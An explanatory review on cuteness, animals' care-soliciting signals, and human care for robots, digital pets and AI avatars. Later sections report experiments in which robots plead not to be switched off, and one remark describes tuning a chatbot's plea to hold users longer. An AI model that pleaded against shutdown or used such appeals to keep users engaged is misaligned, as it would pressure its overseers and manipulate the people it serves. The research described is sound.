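In a second experiment, 32 other children and 58 adults rated single faces for cuteness on a 5-point scale. Infant features raised the ratings slightly. Adults, for example, gave the more infant-like human babies 3.6 and the less infant-like ones 3.0. They gave puppies 4.1 and 4.0, so even the less infant-like puppies scored higher than the more infant-like babies. Across all raters, both puppies and kittens scored reliably higher than human infants.

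Lorenz's features can't easily explain why a puppy scores higher than a human infant on a cuteness scale. By the researchers' measurements, a puppy has a lower forehead, smaller eyes, a longer nose and a wider mouth than a human baby, relative to the size of its head or face. Each eye takes up 12% of the width of its face, compared with 19% for the baby. The puppy's higher score apparently doesn't come from exaggerating an infant's face. Fur, familiarity and a liking for animals are all plausible reasons for it, and none of them requires a supernormal baby schema.

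People seem to judge babies and puppies on a common scale. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013) had 24 students look at either very cute or less cute puppies and then rate human babies on a 6-point scale. The babies scored 3.21 after the very cute puppies and 3.36 after the less cute ones. The gap was much larger when another 24 students looked at babies first, with scores of 3.29 after very cute babies and 4.03 after less cute ones. Very cute faces therefore make ordinary ones look a little less cute, at least for a few minutes.

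The response extends to cars. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, enlarged the headlights of car fronts and made other infant-like changes to them. Facial sensors and cuteness ratings showed that 57 people responded more positively to these cars than to the originals, though they probably didn't want to look after them.

Readiness to act may not extend beyond human infants as easily as judgements of cuteness do. Live Science's *Baby Love May Be Hard-Wired in Human Brain* reports a brain-scanning study of 16 adults in which human infants, but not puppies or kittens, produced activity in regions typically active just before a person picks up or talks to a child. The study was small, and such activity is only an indirect sign of what someone is about to do, but the result is a reason not to treat every judgement of cuteness as the start of caregiving.

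### How much of an innate releaser is left

Kawaguchi and Waller point out that researchers use "baby schema" in two senses. Some use it for infants as a category, and compare babies with adults. Others use it for a set of features that any face can have to a greater or lesser degree, as in the altered photographs. Evidence for one sense is not evidence for the other. For example, people look quickly at a baby's face in a display, but this does not show that larger eyes or a higher forehead drew their attention. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* extends the term to infant-like names and AI avatars.

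Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone predicted cuteness poorly, although a releaser should be a simple feature and large eyes are the obvious candidate. These findings are compatible with the Japanese experiment on eye size, because enlarging the eyes in one face can raise its rating slightly even if eyes explain little of the difference in cuteness between babies. One study that searched for the relevant features, instead of choosing them in advance, found that cuter babies had a wider forehead, a smaller chin, round cheeks and a big smile. People may respond more to the combination of features than to any single one.

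The evidence from other species is thin. Marmosets will press a lever to see a model of an infant, and several kinds of monkey look longer at infants of their own species than at adults, as do chimpanzees but not bonobos. These findings concern infants as a category, and Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that tested whether the facial proportions that people find cute bring a young animal more care from its own species. Chimpanzees rely more on the colour of a face than on its shape when judging age. Some young animals also lack the proportions on the list. A kitten's eyes, for example, are slightly smaller relative to its face than an adult cat's. A strong response to infant facial features could therefore be peculiar to humans, whose babies are unusually helpless and often receive care from people other than their parents.

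It is also uncertain whether the response is inborn. Researchers can test incubator-hatched gull chicks that have never seen a parent, but they can't raise children away from all faces, dolls and cartoons. Infants of three and a half and six months look longer at adults than at other infants. One study found that children aged 7 to 10 already prefer pictures of infants to pictures of adults, while another found no such preference until 13 or 14 in girls and about two years later in boys. The 3- to 6-year-olds in the eye-tracking study did respond to infant features, but they already had years of experience with toys and picture books. Archer (2010) adds that Lorenz's use of "innate" belonged to a classical theory of instinct that ethologists later replaced.

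The evidence supports a weaker version of the idea. Infant features affect how cute a face looks to most groups that researchers have tested, and this tendency may well have an inherited basis. But nobody has found a simple feature that triggers caregiving in people as reliably as a chick's distress call brings the hen.

### From a cute face to costly care

Finding a face cute, wanting to care for its owner and actually giving care are different things. Only giving care requires a person to give up sleep, money or time, or to take a risk. Nearly all the altered-face experiments measured cuteness, and Glocker and colleagues and Endendijk and colleagues also asked about the wish to care. Finding a face cuter does not always strengthen that wish. The men at Drexel saw the more infant-like versions as cuter than the originals but had no greater wish to care for them. None of these experiments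 asked participants to give up anything for a more infant-like face.

*Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which adults pressed keys to keep a face on screen, and put more effort into seeing cute babies. The effort was tiny, and it only got them a longer look. In another experiment, adults preferred the cuter of two infants when choosing which one to adopt or give a toy to, but both choices were hypothetical.

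Evidence from real families is more relevant but harder to interpret. Mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive babies spent more of their time on routine care. Premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive also thrived better. But these studies can't separate the effect of a baby's face from the effects of health and behaviour, because a healthier baby may both look better and do better, and a baby who responds more may get more play.

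In the one direct check on the laboratory ratings, Endendijk and colleagues compared each mother's ratings from the altered-face experiment to her behaviour towards her own child while they shared a picture book for up to ten minutes. Mothers who were more willing to care for the babies on screen were no more sensitive to their own children, and neither were mothers whose ratings depended more on cuteness. The study had only 33 mothers, so it could have missed a weak link, and sharing a picture book gives a mother little reason to protect her child.

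Cuteness is only one of the things that prompt care. Endendijk and colleagues note that the caregiving system responds to appealing features, such as a smile or a cute face, and to signs of distress, such as crying. The two can conflict. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults saw some babies mostly with happy expressions and sounds, and others mostly with sad ones. Afterwards the adults made less effort to look at the sad babies, although babies in distress most need an adult. A silent photograph of a neutral face leaves out the distress signals that also activate the caregiving system, such as a baby's crying or a pet's calls.

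## How cats and dogs solicit human care

Care solicitation is any signal from an animal or machine that prompts a person to give care. One of the best-known studies of it in pets began with a cat called Pepo, whose insistent purring regularly woke Karen McComb, an animal-communication researcher at the University of Sussex. McComb found the sound annoying and hard to ignore, and learned that some other owners' cats did the same. In 2009, *The cry embedded within the purr*, by McComb, Taylor and colleagues, described how this purr differs from other purrs.

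### The purr of a hungry cat

Cats often purr only in private, and fall silent or leave when a stranger arrives. According to the University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation*, researchers therefore trained owners to record their cats at home. They collected purrs from ten cats, and used the term "solicitation purrs" for those the cats made while actively seeking food. The other purrs came from cats that were resting, sitting or being stroked.

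The researchers played all the recordings at the same volume to 50 people, who rated the solicitation purrs as more urgent and less pleasant than the others. People who had never owned a cat could also tell the difference, though owners were slightly better at it, according to National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr*.

An ordinary purr is very low, with a fundamental frequency of 25 to 30 hertz (Russo, Schild and Knörnschild, 2025, *Meows encode less individual information than purrs*). The solicitation purrs also contained a much higher component, at 220 to 520 hertz (380 on average), which resembles a cry or a meow. The stronger this component was, the more urgent and less pleasant the purr sounded to listeners.

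Hungry purrs might differ from contented ones in other ways as well, so the team made versions of the solicitation purrs without the cry-like component. Listeners found the altered purrs less urgent than the originals. They did not find them more pleasant, according to Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015), a biologist's summary of the paper. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to the rest of the sound in these recordings, which was less harmonic than a normal purr. The experiment therefore shows that the cry makes the purr urgent, but the evidence that it makes the purr unpleasant is only correlational. National Geographic goes too far in reporting that listeners could no longer tell the altered purrs from ordinary ones, since the researchers' own summary reports only a drop in urgency.

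The listeners' ratings make it plausible that owners get up sooner or fill the bowl more often when they hear this purr, but the study did not measure either behavior, and none of the listeners had to decide whether to feed a cat.

It also did not establish why the cry sounds urgent. McComb and colleagues suggest that it exploits a sensitivity to the cries of offspring that mammals share. Babies' cries fall between 300 and 600 hertz, according to a news report reposted in Isegoria's *Hungry cats mimic a baby's cry* (2009), which overlaps with the range of the cry-like component. But Russo and colleagues give a range of 208 to 1,000 hertz for meows, which covers the whole component, so listeners may have just recognised a meow. An experimenter could test whether the likeness to an infant matters by shifting the component to other frequencies and checking whether the cry sounds less urgent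 as the component moves away from the range of a baby's cry.

The purr is also a doubtful example of a supernormal stimulus. The researchers isolated a feature that affects how people respond, but they did not compare the purr with a baby's cry, so nobody knows which people find more urgent. McComb thinks people probably tolerate a cry inside a purr better than outright meowing, which suggests that the signal is softened rather than exaggerated.

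### Care prompted by appeal and by discomfort

The altered photographs of babies in the previous section made people more attracted to the faces, and so more inclined to give care. The hungry purr works differently, because listeners liked it less than an ordinary purr. People may look after an animal because they find it appealing or because they find its distress hard to bear, and a signal can prompt care in either way alone.

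The two routes affect behaviour differently. An appealing animal gives people a reason to stay close even when it needs nothing. An unpleasant cry makes people want to stop hearing it, which they can do by helping or by getting out of earshot. An owner woken by a cat at five in the morning, for example, can fill its bowl or shut it in the kitchen. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, the adults who made less effort to look at sad babies were also avoiding a source of discomfort.

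Discomfort itself can mean concern for the cat or irritation at the noise, and ratings of urgency and unpleasantness are compatible with both.

Meows seem to work mainly through discomfort as well. In *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations*, Nicastro and Owren played meows from five situations to listeners, who identified the situation only modestly better than chance. They concluded that a meow carries little specific information and is instead a somewhat negative sound that gets people's attention. The listener then has to work out what the cat wants. But not every meow sounds negative. In *What's in a Meow?* (Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues, 2020), 225 adults heard meows from cats that were waiting for food, alone in an unfamiliar room, or being brushed. They rated the isolated cats' meows as the most negative and the brushed cats' as the most positive.

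### Meows in domestic and wild cats

Adult cats rarely meow at each other but often meow at people, which suggests that living with humans has changed how they use the call. In 2004, Nicastro compared the meows of domestic cats with those of African wildcats. The calls differed in length and pitch, and people found the domestic ones more pleasant. If that difference comes from domestication, people's preferences may have made the meow more appealing over thousands of years, though a hungry cat can still benefit from an unpleasant sound.

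Russo and colleagues compared the variability of 63 meows from four domestic cats with that of 185 archive recordings of five wild species, including cheetahs, cougars and two kinds of wildcat. The domestic meows varied significantly more than those of any wild species. The researchers see this as a sign that domestication made the meow more flexible.

Four cats are a small sample for that conclusion. The African wildcat, the species Nicastro had used, contributed only six calls from three animals. The domestic recordings also came from cats that wanted food or attention from people, whereas the wild ones came from a museum's sound archive, so the different circumstances could explain part of the result.

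The same study found that purrs identify individual cats better than meows do. The researchers had expected the opposite, because cats direct meows at people. Given equal numbers of purrs and meows from the same eight cats, a statistical model assigned 85.5% of purrs and 64.4% of meows to the right cat, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. A purr may depend largely on throat anatomy, while a cat varies its meow according to what it wants and who is listening. At home, an owner usually knows which cat is calling, whichever sound it makes.

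### Dogs' raised eyebrows

Dogs can raise the inner end of the eyebrow, which makes the eye look larger and produces what people call puppy-dog eyes. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, investigated whether this movement helps dogs find a home. They filmed 29 dogs of bull breeds, such as Staffordshire bull terriers, at four British shelters while an experimenter stood in front of each kennel for two minutes, holding out a hand. The researchers counted each dog's facial movements and later noted how many days it had waited for a new home. They excluded two dogs that had stayed unusually long (82 and 87 days).

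Among the remaining 27, dogs that raised their brows more often left sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.50. The researchers fitted this curve to the data:

days in shelter = 114.12 × (number of brow raises)^−0.515

It predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raises its brows five times in the two minutes, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. Each doubling cuts the predicted stay by 30%. Dogs that spent more time wagging their tails stayed longer.

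Adoption is far better evidence of care than a rating, because it commits a person to years of work and expense. But the study only observed a correlation. A more alert dog might move its brows more because it looks around more, and might appeal to visitors for other reasons. The researchers also tested twelve variables, and they acknowledge that no result remains significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The brow raise had a p-value of 0.008, and the corrected threshold would be about 0.004.

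If the effect is real, adopters may have found the dogs more appealing because raising the inner eyebrows makes the eyes look larger, and large eyes are part of the baby schema. People also raise their inner eyebrows when they are sad, so adopters may instead have been uncomfortable seeing a dog that looked unhappy. Waller and colleagues also suggest that the movement exposes more of the white of the eye, which people may find engaging because human eyes show so much of it.

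In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) argued that human preferences had changed the anatomy of dogs' faces. They dissected six dogs and four grey wolves. The dogs had a distinct muscle for raising the inner brow, although according to a note in the paper, the researchers could not find it in the Siberian husky. The wolves typically had only a few muscle fibres there, surrounded by connective tissue. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The dogs raised their brows a median of 10 times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. Dogs and wolves separated about 33,000 years ago, so the researchers concluded that people had favoured dogs with expressive brows, perhaps unknowingly, and that the muscle evolved as a result.

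Later dissections make this history unlikely. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, found a well-developed brow muscle in coyotes. They tested four of their ten coyotes for dog ancestry and found no significant trace, so interbreeding probably doesn't explain the muscle. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found the muscle in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The muscle is probably much older than domestication, and grey wolves have lost most of it.

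People may still have influenced how dogs use the muscle. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which dogs' facial muscles contained mostly fast-twitch fibres, which suit quick expressions, while wolves had more of the slow-twitch fibres that sustain a howl. In another 2025 study, dogs held the raised brow longer than wolves did when greeting people.

It is less clear that dogs raise their brows to communicate. In an earlier experiment, they did so more when a person faced them than when the person had turned away. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, trained 21 dogs, all Labradors except one Labrador cross, to wait at a large box for food or a toy. In one condition a person sat inside the box, looked at the dog and handed over the reward, and in the other a machine released it. The dogs raised their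 brows more often when they faced the machine. Only 6% of the brow raises occurred without an eye movement, so the brow may simply lift when a dog looks around.

The test had flaws. The machine condition always came first, and the dogs were never really alone, because the owner sat nearby and the experimenter was behind a divider. Even so, the result counts against the idea that dogs raise their brows mainly to influence people, though people may still respond when they do. Biologists distinguish a signal, which evolved to convey information, from a cue, which conveys it by accident. Raised brows could help a dog find a home even if they are only a cue.

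### Three origins of solicitation

A call or expression that brings an animal more care can arise through selection over generations, the animal's own learning, its owner's learning, or a combination of these.

Selection requires that animals with more effective signals receive more care and leave more offspring. The best evidence for it in these studies is the difference between domestic and wild meows, but learning could also explain that difference, since house cats grow up among people and most wild cats do not. The brow muscle is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because researchers have since found it in wild species. Kaminski and colleagues point out that adoption from shelters could act as selection today only if the adopted dogs go on to breed, which rules out neutered dogs.

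An individual cat can also learn which sounds get a response from people. According to National Geographic, McComb suspects that ordinary purrs already contain a faint version of the cry, and that cats learn to exaggerate it when it works. She observed that not all cats use the solicitation purr, and that it seems most common in cats that live one-to-one with their owners. In busier households, where people could easily miss a purr, cats tend to meow instead. This fits the idea that cats repeat whatever brings food, though owners in quiet homes may also be more likely to notice the purr. Feral cats' meows also differ acoustically from those of house cats. Because both are the same species, the difference probably comes more from experience with people than from breeding.

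No experiment has yet established whether cats learn the hungry purr or inherit it. *Why Evolution Is True* suggests studying kittens hand-raised from birth, away from their mothers. A more direct test of learning would be to ask owners to feed their cats only after an ordinary purr and see whether the cry in the hungry purr fades.

The evidence that owners learn is stronger. Prato-Previde and colleagues found that fewer than half of their participants could match meows to the right situation, but cat owners did better than other people with the calls from isolation and brushing. In an earlier study they describe, people identified the context of meows better than chance only when the cat was their own. Owners also had an advantage in the purr study, but people without cats heard the urgency in the purr too, so experience can't be the whole explanation. These studies measured how well people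 understand a call, not how readily they act on it.

A cat and its owner can train each other. Feeding a crying cat rewards the cat with food and the owner with quiet, so both have a reason to do the same again. Russo and colleagues think that repeated interactions like this gradually shape a cat's meows until they are specific to that cat and owner. People adjust their voices too, which The Conversation's *Why cats meow at humans more than each other* compares to the baby talk that adults use with infants. The cat doesn't need to understand why its cry works, and a company could likewise find the most effective plea for a chatbot without understanding why it works, by keeping whichever version holds users longest.

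### Pets as exploiters of parental care

In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer argues that pets take advantage of human parental responses. He starts by asking why people become strongly attached to their pets, which give them security as well as receiving their care. This attachment is an evolutionary puzzle because, in theory, an animal that spends resources on another species should leave fewer descendants than one that spends them on its own young.

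Archer argues that pets activate responses that evolved for relationships with other people, especially children. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, he writes that the animals benefit by becoming more numerous, while their owners, once attached, keep caring for them even when human relatives could make better use of the resources. The Independent's *Pets may be after more than affection* (1997) quotes him calling pet-keeping "a form of social parasitism". In *Pet keeping* (2011), he compares owners with birds that raise cuckoos and similar parasites, and calls both behaviours maladaptive.

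This argument explains why people care for animals that do no useful work, but it is weaker at showing that pets harm their owners. A parasite has to leave its host worse off, which for Archer means with fewer surviving descendants. A cuckoo chick clearly does this, because it removes the host's entire brood. A cat costs its owner money and disturbs their sleep, but showing that it is a parasite would require evidence that owners raise fewer children, or invest less in them, than similar people without pets. Archer infers this harm mainly from evolutionary theory.

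Others reply that both sides benefit. John Bradshaw, who studies relations between people and animals, says in Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018) that contact with a well-behaved pet reduces stress, though he considers many popular health claims much less certain. He regards pet-keeping as an intrinsic part of human nature. Scientific American's *The Animal Connection* presents Pat Shipman's broader theory that people began studying and using animals 2.6 million years ago, and that the close relationships that developed had a large effect on human evolution. If these relationships helped people survive, a readiness to care for animals could be an adaptation rather than a misdirected parental response. But benefits to ancient hunters and herders would not show that the benefits of keeping a modern lapdog outweigh the burden of caring for it.

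Bradshaw and Archer disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. Bradshaw's evidence is about how owners feel, while Archer's is about how many descendants they leave. A pet could make its owner happier and still reduce the owner's number of grandchildren, in which case both would be right. *Pets in the Family* (2012), a review in the same handbook as Archer's chapter, finds that the evidence permits few firm conclusions on the evolutionary question.

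Herzog, in *Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015), argues that biology alone does not explain why people keep pets. He accepts that parental urges and a liking for infant-like features make it easier to bond with animals. But pet-keeping varies widely between societies and periods, and dog breeds go in and out of fashion in the United States. Inherited responses change too slowly to explain those shifts, so Herzog attributes most pet-keeping to people copying one another. This limits how much any signal from the animal can explain. A dog's face may affect how its owner treats it, but the owner may have wanted that breed because other people had it.

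Archer's theory also doesn't require the animal to fake anything. The cats that made solicitation purrs were actively seeking food, which house cats depend on people to provide. They do need to eat, even if an exaggerated cry may get them fed earlier than their owners would like.

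## Care for robots, digital pets and cute avatars

The Tamagotchi is an egg-shaped digital pet that the Japanese toymaker Bandai launched in 1996. Unlike a house cat, it needs only a battery, but its owner still has to feed it, play with it, clean up its droppings and give it medicine. The first version had three buttons and a small grey screen that could show only a crude version of Lorenz's infant features. Bandai had nevertheless sold more than 98 million of the toys by 2025. If owners feel protective towards the creature, it is probably because of what it does rather than how it looks.

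### A need that grows when ignored

A Tamagotchi has one meter for hunger and another for happiness, and both run down with time. When a meter empties, the pet calls for attention. The owner works out what is wrong and refills the meter by pressing buttons to serve a meal or start a game. If the owner does nothing, droppings appear on the screen, then the pet gets sick and a skull appears beside it, and eventually it dies. Japanese versions mark the death with a ghost and a headstone, and English-language versions with an angel.

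Unlike a photograph of a baby, Bandai's digital pet keeps calling for care, visibly improves when it gets it, and deteriorates further the longer it is neglected. Feeding the pet also stops the call, so the owner is rewarded with quiet, much as when feeding a hungry cat. But a cat has to learn which cries work on its owner, while Bandai's designers decided in advance how often the toy would call and how soon it would die.

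They also made it hard to take a break. On the original toy, the only way to stop time was to open the clock setting. Later models had a pause function, which Bandai then replaced with a paid babysitting feature.

Other parts of the design work in the owner's favour. The pet sometimes calls when neither meter is empty, then refuses to eat or play. The correct response is to scold it, so the game rewards owners who recognise when the pet is begging without need. A pet that gets good care early on also grows into an adult that needs less attention. A company that earned its money from the time people spent with the pet would have little reason to include either feature.

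Knox and colleagues cite a 1997 report of children's distress when their neglected Tamagotchis died. The distress suggests that the children cared about the pets, but a child may also be upset at losing days of progress in a game, or ashamed of having failed at it. To separate these explanations, researchers could give other children a toy with the same meters, alarms and final loss, but with an engine to keep running instead of a pet to keep alive. If these children were just as upset when the engine stopped, the distress would not depend on the toy being a pet.

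Knox and colleagues also describe a gentler ending, in which a well-raised Tamagotchi finds a partner and leaves without dying. They suggest it as a model for ending relationships with AI companions. But on toys that can breed, the departing parent leaves a baby behind, and the owner has to start again.

### Toys that can put a need into words

Bandai still makes digital pets, and released the Tamagotchi Paradise in 2025. A traditional digital pet can only repeat the calls its designers gave it, while a toy that runs on a language model, such as one of Curio's stuffed animals for young children, can make up new sentences. Curio's toys also have the soft surface and rounded body that Lorenz listed and that experiments with photographs leave out.

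A toy solicits care when it tells a child that it will be lonely in the cupboard. A toy that tells stories and answers questions mostly serves the child, even if it has a soft body and a voice. The manufacturer can influence this behavior through the instructions it gives the toy's AI model, but the model may also play a lonely toy without being told to, because lonely toys are common in children's stories.

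A tester could say goodbye to a talking toy, leave it alone for an hour or put it down in the middle of a game, and record its replies. The wording can change between conversations, so the test would need many repetitions. Testing matters particularly for toys aimed at three-year-olds, who are less able than adults to remind themselves that the toy is a machine.

The preface to *Facing Social Robots* (Menne, 2020), a doctoral thesis on emotional reactions to robots, describes Jibo, a household robot that announced its own "death" when its servers were about to shut down. People mourned it. The announcement was accurate in that Jibo depended on those servers, but owners could not save it by taking better care of it, as they could a Tamagotchi.

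### Infant-like avatars and animal-like robots

Giving an AI system an infant-like appearance changes what people expect of it. In *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (October 2026), Zhang and Liu gave Chinese university students the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The students estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely a decision-maker in the control room was to divert it.

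In the first experiment, the decision-maker was called either Liu Guo or Liu Guoguo, because a repeated syllable sounds childlike in a Chinese name. The second used photographs of a babyfaced person and a more mature one, and the third used cuter and less cute pictures of an AI system. The estimates below are adjusted for what the students said they would do themselves.

| What varied | Participants | Estimate for infant-like version | Estimate for other version |
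|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 205 | 59.6 | 69.3 |
| Human face | 307 | 55.1 | 67.9 |
| AI avatar | 346 | 62.8 | 71.8 |

The researchers had expected warmth to explain the difference. Students did rate the cute avatar as warmer, at 4.6 against 3.7 on a 7-point scale. But students who saw more warmth in an avatar thought it more likely to divert the trolley, the opposite of what that explanation requires. The cute avatar may have seemed too passive to divert the trolley, which requires someone to act.

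The study measured moral expectations rather than care. The students never said whether they wanted to protect the avatar, and had no chance to do anything for it. They also never interacted with it, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. However, the two human faces may have differed in more than how babyish they looked. If the result holds, people may be less wary of a cute AI because they expect it to do less harm, without wanting to look after it. Zhang and Liu also cite earlier studies in which people were more forgiving of cute avatars after a service failure. That is closer to how adults treat a child, although forgiving a chatbot's mistake takes very little effort.

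Menne compared how much pity people felt for Pleo, a toy dinosaur; Reeti, a robot with more human-like looks; and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Participants watched videos in which someone treated one of the robots kindly or tortured it. They felt the most pity for the tortured dinosaur and the least for the vacuum cleaner.

The dinosaur ranked above the more human-like robot, much as people rate puppies as cuter than babies. But these robots differ in many ways besides their shape, so we can't tell from the ranking which feature was responsible. Menne also showed each robot either reacting emotionally or not, which is a cleaner comparison because the shape stays the same. Viewers felt stronger emotions when the robots reacted, so a machine's behaviour matters as well as its appearance.

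### Helplessness without a baby's face

Some striking stories involve machines that look nothing like an infant. Menne retells one from a 2007 article about a test in Arizona of a five-foot mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect. The robot cleared mines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. Its creator, Mark Tilden, was delighted when it kept dragging itself forward on its last leg. The army colonel in charge could not bear to watch and stopped the test because he considered it inhumane.

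The robot had no cute face and made no plea, but it kept going despite severe damage, and that was apparently enough to make the colonel stop the test. Stopping a military test is also more consequential than choosing a number on a pity scale. But this is a single secondhand anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the damage, the movement or the persistence affected the colonel most.

Other cases are harder to interpret. An explosives technician whose robot had been torn apart refused a replacement because he wanted his "Scooby-Doo" back. He may have felt protective, but he may also have valued a machine that had taken risks in his place. Some Roomba owners clean the floor themselves so that the robot can rest, which takes up time the robot was bought to save. Yet the Roomba drew the least pity in Menne's experiment.

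Movement can make even a simple machine seem social. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, cites experiments in which people saw a robotic desk lamp's gestures as attentive and other robots' gestures as caring or interested. But a machine that seems attentive or caring appeals to people's attachment system. To appeal to their caregiving system, it would have to move as if something were wrong with it.

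One experiment that Menne describes came closer to testing this. It used Keepon, a small yellow robot shaped like a snowman, in a counting game. People were more likely to help when the robot talked in an expressive voice about distress, whether its own or someone else's, than when it expressed no distress. Helping is better evidence than a rating, but the players may also have helped because the expressive voice made the game more fun, or because it seemed rude to refuse.

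### Displays of pain

Researchers have often used Pleo, a toy dinosaur, in studies of robot pain. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. Some participants had spent ten minutes with the robot beforehand, and the others had never seen it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the study had 40 volunteers, and Pleo purred and babbled in the kind video but cried and made choking noises in the other.

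The volunteers' skin conductance rose during the torture video, a sign of arousal, but their heart rate did not change. They felt worse after that video than after the kind one and expressed concern for the robot. Having met Pleo before made no difference.

Nobody had told the volunteers to help or harm the robot, so they weren't following instructions. But crying and choking are unpleasant sounds whoever makes them, and skin conductance can't distinguish pity from disgust or irritation. The volunteers also saw both videos, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected a difference. The concern they expressed is the most direct evidence of care, but it is also the response they could most easily have given out of politeness to the researchers.

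Later work addressed part of this problem. Menne and a colleague showed each of 62 people only one of the two videos and analysed their facial expressions. People who saw the torture lowered their brows, a movement associated with negative emotions, and reported feeling worse than those who saw the kind treatment. A further study with Reeti had similar results. The emotional reaction therefore seems reliable, though researchers can't identify its cause from a lowered brow any better than from skin conductance.

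Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues also scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of someone treating a human, a robot or a box either kindly or cruelly. According to Menne, emotion-related regions were active in all conditions, including those with the box. When the researchers compared the videos of the human and the robot being tortured, the right putamen responded more strongly to the human. They associated this region with empathy and distress, but the researchers who studied women looking at babies treated it as part of the reward system, so activity there can't show which of these responses a viewer is having.

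Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical brain activity in 15 adults viewing pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. A later part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of either kind of hand. An earlier part increased only for human pain, but the difference between humans and robots fell just short of statistical significance. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, point out that such studies have used a narrow range of pictures. They tested 39 adults with more varied human and robot faces and subtler depictions of pain.

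People may also respond to a person they imagine controlling the machine. In another study that Menne reviews, children gave electric shocks to Mung, an egg-shaped robot whose elastic skin changes colour to show bruises. They felt more empathy when they had seen a picture of someone operating the robot remotely than when it seemed to act on its own. The bruises were the same in both cases, so the display of injury can't explain the difference.

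Disapproving of cruelty to a robot is different from caring about the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 videos of abuse and found no significant difference between their moral judgements of abusing a robot and of abusing a human. The viewers may not have cared equally about both victims, since someone might condemn a man for kicking a robot because of what it suggests about the man.

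### A robot that asked to stay on

When a robot pleads, people have a specific request to grant or refuse. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had the chance to switch it off, when it began to beg for its life. IEEE Spectrum reports that they hesitated for 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The experiment had no silent robot for comparison, so it did not measure how much the begging added to the delay. People may also have hesitated longer out of respect for a capable partner more than concern for a helpless one.

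In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot pleads not to be switched off. They told participants, almost all of them students, that they were helping to improve an algorithm. Over about ten minutes, each participant planned a week of activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then answered its questions about preferences such as pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's responses.

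The robot Nao joked with some participants about eating a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. With others, it only confirmed their answers and moved on. Afterwards the experimenter told all the participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With half of each group, Nao then said "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark.

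Most people who heard Nao object to being switched off still tried to do so, but 13 of the 43 left it on, compared with only one of the 42 who heard no objection. Ten minutes of jokes and personal stories from the robot had no significant effect on the decision.

The researchers asked the 14 people who had left the robot on to explain why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving Nao on | People |
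|---|---|
| Felt sorry for it | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Thought they had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Surprised by the objection | 1 |

The eight people who felt sorry for Nao mentioned its fear, so they must have heard the objection. They are about a fifth of those who heard it and the clearest cases of care in the experiment. One of them, a 21-year-old man, explained that a good person does not want to make anything or anyone afraid. Respecting the robot's will is harder to classify, because people also comply with requests out of politeness. Curiosity and fear of making a mistake have little to do with care.

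Hesitation is even harder to interpret. Among people who did try to switch Nao off, those who had heard it object waited 10 seconds on average, and the others waited 4.7. But the delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike Nao pleaded, and only 6.2 seconds when a friendly one did. If affection for the robot caused the delay, the friendly version should have produced the longer one. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine, so people needed time to make sense of it. Delays after the businesslike Nao pleaded also varied greatly, so a few very slow people may have raised the average.

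Other results suggested a bond. People liked the friendly Nao more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed after the decision. But liking the robot did not make them hesitate longer. Many were not greatly troubled, since the average rating for ease of the decision was 75 out of 101. Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the objection also made no reliable difference to hesitation time.

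The experimenter's wording may have masked some reluctance to switch Nao off. When asked whether the announcement had been a request or a free choice, participants on average placed it near the middle of the scale, so some who switched Nao off may have thought they were following instructions. Participants also knew that cameras were recording. On the other hand, they lost nothing by leaving the robot on.

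### Pity against orders

People are poor at predicting how kindly they will treat a robot. Menne described to one group of participants a situation in which a Nao robot orders them to punish Pleo, a robot dinosaur. Only 20% said they would definitely do it. In a live version with 119 other people, all but one obeyed. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because the 20% leaves out anyone who would only probably punish the dinosaur.

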